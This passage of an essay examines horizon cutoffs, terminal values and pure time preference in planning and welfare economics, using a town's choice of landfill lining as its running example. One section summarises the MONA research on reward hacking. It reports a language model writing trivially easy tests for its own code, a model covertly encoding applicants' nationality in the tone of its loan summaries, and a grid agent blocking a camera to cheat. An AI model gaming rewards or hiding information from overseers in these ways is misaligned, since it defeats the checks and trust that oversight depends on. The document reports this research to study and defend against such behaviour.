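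A town can make the same mistake. Suppose a lining will fail in year 95, at a loss of 1,000 units, and a coating that costs 400 would delay the failure until year 105. With a 100-year horizon and a terminal value of zero, the engineer scores the coating at −400 and doing nothing at −1,000. She buys the coating, and the town loses 1,400 units in all. If her horizon is rolling, the failure falls within it again five years later, and she has the same reason to buy another coating. An engineer who assigned a terminal value of −1,000 to a lining about to fail would have refused the first coating.

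An accidental error in the terminal value would sometimes favour delay and sometimes not. But a planner who searches many options for the highest score will find the ones that push losses past T, because those score well, and having more options gives her more ways to do this.

Programmers can reduce the problem by extending the search from unstable positions until no major capture is pending. Berliner showed that the horizon effect could still cause arbitrary errors in programs that did this but kept a maximum depth. In his own program, CAPS-II, he tried to let each line of search end naturally. It regularly searched 10 half-moves ahead, when the best programs of the time searched 5, and it solved some deep tactical problems that they could not. It still needed a good terminal value, however, and it did not play a good complete game, partly because it had little knowledge with which to judge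 quiet positions.

### Time limits in the task and in training

Programmers often train a learning program in short episodes, resetting it after each one so that it experiences many different situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes these resets from time limits that belong to the task itself. A football match ends after a fixed time, but a walking robot should keep walking after its training episode stops. The paper describes treating a training reset as the end of the task as a common mistake.

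Their simplest example has two states. In state A, an agent can stay, for no reward, or jump to state B, for a reward of 1. Once in B, it can never leave and incurs a penalty of 1 at every step. If the task ends after T steps, the agent should wait in A and jump at the last moment. But if the task continues after T, the penalties after jumping never end. An agent that treats the training limit as the end of the task still learns to jump.

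The same thing happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose reward depends on moving forward. When Pardo and colleagues trained it in episodes of 300 steps and told it how much time remained, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued, so this behaviour is good for a 300-step task but useless if the robot is supposed to keep moving.

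For tasks that continue past the time limit, the training program added the estimated value of the state the robot had reached when time ran out. With this change, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The training horizon still limited how much the robot experienced at a time, but it no longer limited which rewards counted. Adding a terminal value in this way removes the cutoff but leaves any other discounting in place. Here, the program still used a discount factor γ of 0.99, so a reward 200 steps away had a weight of 0.13.

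### When somebody else judges the future

A designer may want an agent to ignore later rewards even when it could predict them well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose this in *MONA* to protect against reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. An agent that plans over many steps may do this in ways no human recognises, so they train the agent to maximise only the reward for its next action, which is the same as setting γ to zero. That reward includes an overseer's approval, which is based on how useful the overseer expects the action to be later.

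In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training over both steps, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. The model trained with MONA received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for the code did not affect how it learned to write tests. It earned a lower total reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

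In another experiment, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided from the summary alone. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more critically when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

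Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version in which the agent maximises its rewards over the next M steps plus the overseer's approval at the end. This has the same form as the engineer's sum with a terminal value. They contrast the cutoff with a discount factor, under which the influence of later rewards only fades. With the cutoff, the agent isn't trained to maximise any reward past M. If M is more than 1, later rewards can still affect the agent indirectly, because they influence how it will act over the next few steps, and those actions affect the rewards it does maximise. Farquhar and colleagues find this influence hard to predict but think it is probably less harmful than training the agent on the later rewards directly. Leaving out later rewards makes a hard cutoff objectionable as a moral standard, but it is useful here because the designer doesn't want the agent to be the one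 that plans for the distant future.

How well this works depends on the quality of the approval. In a small grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera, but could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. With accurate approval, an agent that looked one step ahead did the task properly. With noisier approval, it had to look further ahead to succeed, and looking too far ahead led it to cheat. The hidden use of nationality returned when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for loan summaries on the decisions a frozen copy of the model later made.

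The MONA paper acknowledges that an agent trained with its method won't learn good strategies that the overseer can't recognise. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it. MONA also does nothing about reward hacking within a single step, and the paper did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

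An agent trained with MONA has the shortest possible horizon, but how much weight it gives later people depends on what its overseer approves. The agent will learn to choose the expensive lining if the overseer counts the poisoned well in full, and the cheap one if the overseer approves whatever looks good next year.

### A terminal value that discounts

Suppose a planner's terminal value is always a fixed fraction β of the welfare that will really follow. She then gives welfare a weight of 1 up to T and β afterwards. If β is 0, she has a hard cutoff, and if β is 1, she doesn't discount. In the orchard example, the true terminal value is 80 and the timber is worth 30, so she fells the trees if β is below 0.375, even if she gives later welfare some weight.

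A bias like this can enter through a price. Suppose she values the orchard at its sale price in year 20, and buyers discount its yearly yield at 8 percent. Forty years of fruit are then worth about 24 units, so she fells the trees. Some of the 8 percent may reflect risk or economic growth, but any part that reflects the buyers' impatience is pure time preference. She adopts that preference when she uses their price, even though she gives full weight to every year before T.

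She can check for such a bias by moving the horizon. With an accurate terminal value, keeping the orchard scores 40 + 80 = 120 with a horizon of 20 years and 42 + 78 = 120 with a horizon of 21. If she counts only half of the welfare after the horizon, it scores 40 + 40 = 80 and then 42 + 39 = 81. The total keeps rising as the horizon lengthens because each year that moves inside it goes from half weight to full weight. Pardo and colleagues' program used a similar comparison to learn its values, moving its estimate for each state towards the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

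If the totals stay the same wherever she puts T, the horizon determines only how much of the future she works out in detail, and she can choose it by how much work the calculation takes. But this check compares her terminal value only with her own forecasts. If both leave out the poisoned well, the totals will agree at every horizon but still be wrong.

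## Whether any defence of pure time preference supports a cutoff

Suppose the engineer leaves out the poisoned well because she thinks people in year 120 matter less than people now. That is pure time preference, which a few philosophers and economists defend. But a defence supports her cutoff only if it justifies weights that stay at 1 for a century and then drop to zero.

*Temporal Discounting and Climate Change* (Kelleher 2024) describes a positive δ as a hurdle. If δ is 1 percent, a policy that reduces people's well-being by 1 unit this year has to increase it by at least 1.01 units next year. The engineer sets no hurdle before year 100 and an infinite one at the horizon, so an argument for a slightly higher hurdle does not support her cutoff.

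### Whose point of view the sum takes

Kelleher (2017), in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*, argues that philosophers' standard account of pure time preference attributes to economists a view they need not hold. Many philosophers assume that an economist's sum measures value from no particular point of view. Ramsey wrote as a utilitarian, but later economists can use his mathematics to describe what a particular group has reason to care about. Someone who cares more about his wife than about other people doesn't think that other people have a lower moral status.

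Kelleher considers three further objections and concludes that pure time preference might still be defensible in certain circumstances. But he ends with an argument that he thinks would be decisive, if it is sound, against pure time preference as much of welfare economics now uses it. So in criticising the philosophers, he is not endorsing the rates economists choose.

### Caring less about more distant relatives

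If we can take a group's point of view when computing the sum, the group's ties to later people may matter. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, considers "discounting for kinship". The next generation will be our children, nieces and nephews, and under common-sense morality we are allowed to care more about them than about strangers. We are allowed to care somewhat less about our grandchildren, and less again about each later generation. The weights fall over time because later generations are more distant relatives, so a great-great-grandchild would have the same weight whether she was born in year 100 or year 140.

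Parfit had rejected this as a basis for an ordinary discount rate. He held that special relations make no difference when we inflict grave harm, which would mean that kinship could not reduce the moral weight of poisoning a well at all. Mogensen finds this view hard to believe. Many people would divert a runaway trolley from five strangers towards one, but they would have a much stronger reason not to if the one were their own child. The example supports giving relatives extra weight, but it does not show that a stranger's death may count for almost nothing.

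Parfit's other objection is that kinship adds something to the concern we owe everybody, and only this addition shrinks as the family tie weakens. A remote descendant should therefore never count for less than a stranger living now. A constant discount rate eventually breaks this rule. In the 2019 draft of *The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿*, Mogensen calculates that, at 1.5 percent a year, people 500 years from now have a weight of 1/1,710. To justify that, we would have to value a benefit to one of us above the same benefit to each of 1,710 strangers alive today, which he considers excessive loyalty to one's clan. He suggests that the weight should never fall below 1/500. A constant rate of 1.5 percent would fall below that floor after about 417 years, so he does not propose a single annual rate.

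To see what such weights look like, suppose the extra concern halves with each generation of thirty years:

w = 1/500 + (499/500) × (1/2)^n

where n is the number of generations. The discount rate starts at about 2.3 percent a year, falls to 1.1 percent by year 270 and is only about 0.01 percent by year 500. The poisoned well of year 120, four generations away, counts for 64 units. If the same leak came in year 500, or in year 50,000, it would count for 2 units. That is still twice what the cheap lining saves, so a town that discounted for kinship in this way would buy the expensive lining however late the leak came.

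Weights with a floor are not exponential, so the town will sometimes reverse its plans without learning anything new. Mogensen thinks this is acceptable for a society, though perhaps not for a person. The people who reverse a plan are different from those who made it, and have their own children and grandchildren to favour.

But kinship covers only relatives. If newcomers settle near the pit and their families drink from the well in year 120, the engineer has no family tie to them that weakens with time, so kinship gives no reason to favour unrelated people who live earlier. Mogensen sees the same difficulty in climate policy. A rich country that chooses between cutting emissions and funding clean water abroad is mostly choosing between two groups of strangers, and kinship gives it no reason to favour those alive today.

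Mogensen replies that some decisions belong to humanity as a whole. Suppose Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two parents can save exactly two people, but only by acting together. Neither parent has a reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they seem to have most reason to save their two children. In the same way, everyone now alive might together have reason to favour the next generation, since all its members will be our descendants. He leaves open what kind of group this is and how its reasons relate to those of its members.

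This view leaves no living strangers to set a floor, but Mogensen does not think this allows steeper discounting. If we discovered people on other planets tomorrow, we would owe them some concern. It would be odd if our duties to our descendants depended on whether such people happened to exist. He also thinks morality requires much less partiality than it permits. A parent may, but need not, buy her child an expensive present instead of giving the money to a charity for children in extreme poverty.

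### Nearness in time itself

In the argument from kinship, the date stands in for something else, but Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the claim, which Sidgwick rejected, that nearness in time itself strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. He considers someone trapped in a bunker who can disable only one of two missiles. One will kill all 5,000 people in a town in five days, and the other will kill all 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Lloyd reports that many of the people he has asked would save the 5,000.

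This intuition requires very little discounting, since any rate above about 0.26 percent a year makes the 6,000 later deaths count for less than the 5,000 earlier ones. An evaluator with a fifty-year cutoff would also save the first town, but she would do so even if it had one inhabitant and the second had a billion.

Lloyd's explanation is that people who live close together in time share a field of responsibility. I can have a duty to influence an event only if I can still affect it. Someone alive in five days will be able to affect almost all the same events, while someone alive in seventy years will have missed seventy years of them. Lloyd compares this bond to friendship or shared nationality, which many philosophers accept as a source of special duties.

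He admits that he cannot yet define how much two such fields overlap. If time has no end, what the person in the bunker shares with either town is endless, and seventy years seems unlikely to make much difference to it. The explanation also applies only to people who have duties themselves, so it gives no reason to discount harm to infants or animals just because the harm comes later.

Even so, Lloyd rejects weights that shrink towards zero, because he thinks no delay could justify saving one person today instead of a billion later. Like Mogensen, he holds that a special duty strengthens a general duty we owe to everyone, so the weight levels off above zero. His explanation doesn't produce a sudden drop either, because people in year 101 can affect everything that people in year 100 can, except for one year's events.

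### How much the present must give up

The economist Kenneth Arrow defended a positive rate of pure time preference on the grounds that a zero rate would require too much saving. According to Mogensen, Arrow calculated that a society with an endless horizon and no pure time preference should save at least two-thirds of its income, which Arrow called an "incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation".

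A simple model gives the same figure. Suppose all of a town's income comes from capital that earns a constant return r. If the town saves a share s of its income, its capital and consumption grow at the rate sr. On the best path, r equals the consumption discount rate, δ + ηg. Substituting sr for g and solving for s gives

s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

If δ is zero, s is 1/η, so with η at 1.5 the town should save two-thirds of its income whatever the return. With a return of 4 percent and δ at 2 percent, the share falls to one-third. But raising η to 3 while leaving δ at zero also gives one-third. The town can therefore save less by giving more weight to the fact that later people will be richer, without discounting their welfare because they live later. Mogensen makes the same point about η, and adds that assumptions about technical progress also matter.

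Parfit's answer to this worry was to limit what any generation must give up, regardless of dates. A discount rate does not limit what the town may owe to people who need help next year, and it can excuse the town from efforts that nobody would find demanding. A rule that no generation has to give up more than a tenth of its welfare would protect the town from Arrow's savings rate, but would not excuse it from giving up 1 unit for the expensive lining to prevent a loss of 1,000.

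Christian Tarsney objects that, if heavy demands justified discounting later people, they would also justify discounting poor people who live far away. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Kian Mintz-Woo agrees that nobody should discount for distance in space but thinks the two demands differ enormously in size. He says that ending extreme poverty might cost each rich person little if the rich coordinated, whereas giving full weight to everybody who may ever live could make present people slaves to the future. The demands do differ in size, but that difference supports a limit on total sacrifice, and the same limit would apply if enough living people were in need.

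Discounting for kinship does not remove Arrow's worry either. If a future person's weight never falls below 1/500 of ours, a future population 500 times as large as ours counts for at least as much as we do. Mogensen accepts that present people may have to make very great sacrifices.

### A rate of 0.12 percent for outcomes the model leaves out

Mintz-Woo's own reason for a positive δ is that events outside an analyst's model, such as extinction, might happen. He requires that the chance of the event not depend on the policy, and that once the event has happened, the rest of the future be equally good under every policy. A plague unrelated to the climate could fail the second condition, because it would kill more people if the policy had led to a larger population.

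He estimates a rate for climate policy from three such events. He puts the chance of human extinction from causes other than climate change at about 10 percent by 2100, or 0.1 percent a year, the same rate the Stern Review uses. He puts the chance that humanity will have left Earth by then at about 1 percent, or 0.01 percent a year. He uses the same figure for the chance that people stay but climate policy no longer affects them, perhaps because they live under domes. The three rates add up to 0.12 percent a year.

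The estimates are openly speculative, and one contains a slip. Mintz-Woo gives an upper limit of 0.42 percent a year for extinction and equates it with a chance of about 50 percent by 2100. Over the 81 years from 2019, when he published the paper, that rate gives a chance of only about 29 percent. A 50 percent chance would require about 0.86 percent a year.

At 0.12 percent a year, the poisoned well counts for 866 units, and the weight takes almost 580 years to halve. Like a hazard rate, his δ does not express pure time preference. He prefers a rate to a list of scenarios because the analyst then needs to know only that extinction would be equally good or bad under every policy, not how good or bad it would be.

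His argument does not support a cutoff, not even the 2100 endpoint in many of the economic models of climate change he discusses. At his rate, welfare in 2100 still has about 91 percent of its weight, but a model that ends there gives the next year no weight. He tentatively suggests applying the same rate for a while after analysts can no longer assign probabilities, since any particular year for the change from known to unknown risks would be arbitrary.

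### Ranking futures that never end

A more technical argument for discounting is that an undiscounted sum may be unable to rank futures that never end. Tjalling Koopmans in 1960 and Peter Diamond in 1965 found that a rule for ranking such futures cannot treat all dates equally and also meet certain other attractive conditions.

Describe each future as Chichilnisky does, as an endless list of generations' welfare levels between 0 and 1. Diamond's result concerns a rule that meets four conditions:

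- It ranks every pair of lists, and if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- If one generation is better off and nobody is worse off, the list is better.
- If two generations swap their welfare levels, the list is neither better nor worse.
- Rankings do not jump. If a series of lists comes closer and closer to a final list, and every list in the series is at least as good as B, then the final list is at least as good as B.

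The conflict is easiest to prove if lists count as closer the more generations they agree on from the start. Let A₁ be the list in which generation 1 has a welfare of 1 and everyone else has 0, let A₂ be the list in which only generation 2 has 1, and so on. Swapping two generations turns any later list into A₁, so all the lists are equally good. But A₁₀₀₀ agrees with a list of all zeros for the first 999 generations, and later lists agree with it for even longer. Because rankings do not jump as lists get closer, the list of zeros must be at least as good as A₁. Yet one generation is better off in A₁ and nobody is worse off, so A₁ must be better than the list of zeros, and no rule can satisfy both requirements.

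This proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, because treating two futures as nearly the same when they differ only in the distant future presupposes that the distant future matters little. Diamond's theorem is harder to dismiss because it also holds when two futures count as close only if every generation has nearly the same welfare in both.

Koopmans assumed that if two futures begin with the same first generation, removing it and moving all the others one step earlier leaves their ranking unchanged. Together with continuity and some independence between generations, this assumption leads to exponential weights. The engineer's cutoff violates this assumption. Two futures that differ only in year 101 are tied in her sum, but if she removes the first year, the difference moves to year 100 and breaks the tie.

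One can keep equal treatment by giving up a different condition. Mintz-Woo notes that Broome takes Koopmans's result as a reason to reject continuity. The overtaking criterion, which Carl Christian von Weizsäcker and other economists developed in the 1960s, gives up both continuity and the requirement to rank every pair of futures. Like Brock and Mitra's standard for endless plans, it compares running totals. One future is better than another if its total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead by at least some fixed amount. Of the two linings, the cheap one is 1 unit ahead through year 119, and the expensive one is 999 units ahead from year 120 onward. The criterion therefore ranks the expensive lining higher without using a discount rate.

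| Rule | Ranks every pair | Counts every improvement | Treats all dates equally | Avoids jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hard cutoff at T | Yes | No | Only up to T | Yes |
| Overtaking | No | Yes | Yes, for swaps | No |

Overtaking has its own problems. If the difference between two futures' running totals alternates for ever between +1 and −1, the criterion does not rank them. Its rankings can also change abruptly. Giving every generation a billionth of a unit is better than giving a whole unit to the first generation alone, because the tiny gains eventually add up to more than 1. The same is true of any smaller positive gain, but the ranking reverses when the gain is zero. Arrow's worry also applies here, since enough tiny later benefits can outweigh any sacrifice.

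Someone who expects humanity to end one day can avoid the problem, because a constant extinction risk of 0.12 percent a year makes the total weight finite, at about 833. Mintz-Woo suggests using his rate in this way. With or without that expectation, the theorems don't support a cutoff, because a cutoff violates the Pareto principle as well as equal treatment.

### What experts and other people think of the pure rate

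Economists disagree about δ, but few would use a high value. In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The most common answer for the pure rate was zero, the median was 0.5 percent a year and the mean was 1.1 percent. The poisoned well counts for about 549 units at the median rate and 267 at the mean.

Philosophers are more hostile to a positive rate. Lloyd, who disagrees with them, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's description of the profession as "nearly unanimous in rejecting" it. Nesje, Drupp and colleagues put similar questions to philosophers, and the title of their 2023 paper gives the main finding: *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The two groups can agree because, in the Ramsey formula, a higher η can offset a lower δ. With growth at 1.5 percent, an economist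 with δ at 0.5 percent and η at 1 gets a consumption discount rate of 2 percent, and so does a philosopher with δ at zero and η at 1.33.

The general public's views are harder to determine. Lloyd discusses a survey that Shane Frederick published in 2003, in which 64 percent of respondents said a death from pollution next year and one in 100 years were equally bad. But when Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save in 100 years to match one that saves 100 lives this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2 percent a year. In another question, 54 percent preferred saving 100 lives now and 50 in 25 years to saving 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves ten more people.

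Lloyd sees no contradiction, since someone can think two deaths equally bad and still feel a stronger duty to prevent the earlier one. Frederick himself had doubts about the answers that favoured discounting. Asking people to trade present lives against later ones may suggest to them that they ought to discount, and they may doubt that the later lives would really be saved. Even if we take the answers at face value, a person who would exchange 100 lives now for 324 in a century still gives each later life almost a third of the weight of a present one.

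### People outside the moral community

The philosopher Martin Golding came closest to defending a real cutoff. In *Obligations to Future Generations* (1972), he held that we have obligations only to members of our moral community, and that future people belong to it if our idea of a good life is also one we should want for them. The more distant a generation is, the less we know about how it will live and what would be good for it. He concluded that we should concern ourselves mainly with the generations soon after ours, and doubted that we have any obligation to remote ones.

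If the community ended at a known date, this would produce the engineer's weights, 1 for members and 0 for everyone afterwards. But customs and ideals change gradually, and no year separates people who share ours from people who don't. According to Lloyd, Avner de-Shalit, a later defender of a community-based view, holds that we should give priority to people closer in time to the extent that they belong more fully to our community. The weights would then decline gradually. Mogensen considers a related bond, the experience of living through the same historical events, and finds it too weak to support any significant discount.

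Membership also need not decline with distance in time. A religious order might keep its ideals for 500 years, while the grandchildren of a town's residents might reject everything the residents value. Under Golding's view, the residents would then have more reason to protect the order's members in year 500 than their own grandchildren in year 60, and no weight function based on time could represent this.

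Golding's point about ignorance is reasonable for some decisions. A town cannot know which festivals or styles of building people will want in 300 years, so it has little reason to pay for them now. But it does not need to share those people's ideals to know that poison in their water will hurt them. Even if Golding were right that we need not plan for remote generations or promote their good, we might still be obliged not to harm them, for example by leaving them a poisoned well.

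For the weight to reach exactly zero, the town would have to owe nothing to people outside its community, including those alive now. If a neighbouring town with different ideals drew on the same groundwater, the engineer would have to give no weight to poisoning that water this year. Anyone who thinks the engineer must give those neighbours some weight has accepted a minimum weight for later strangers too. If that minimum is above one-thousandth, a loss of 1,000 units outweighs the 1 unit that the cheap lining saves, in year 120 or any later year.
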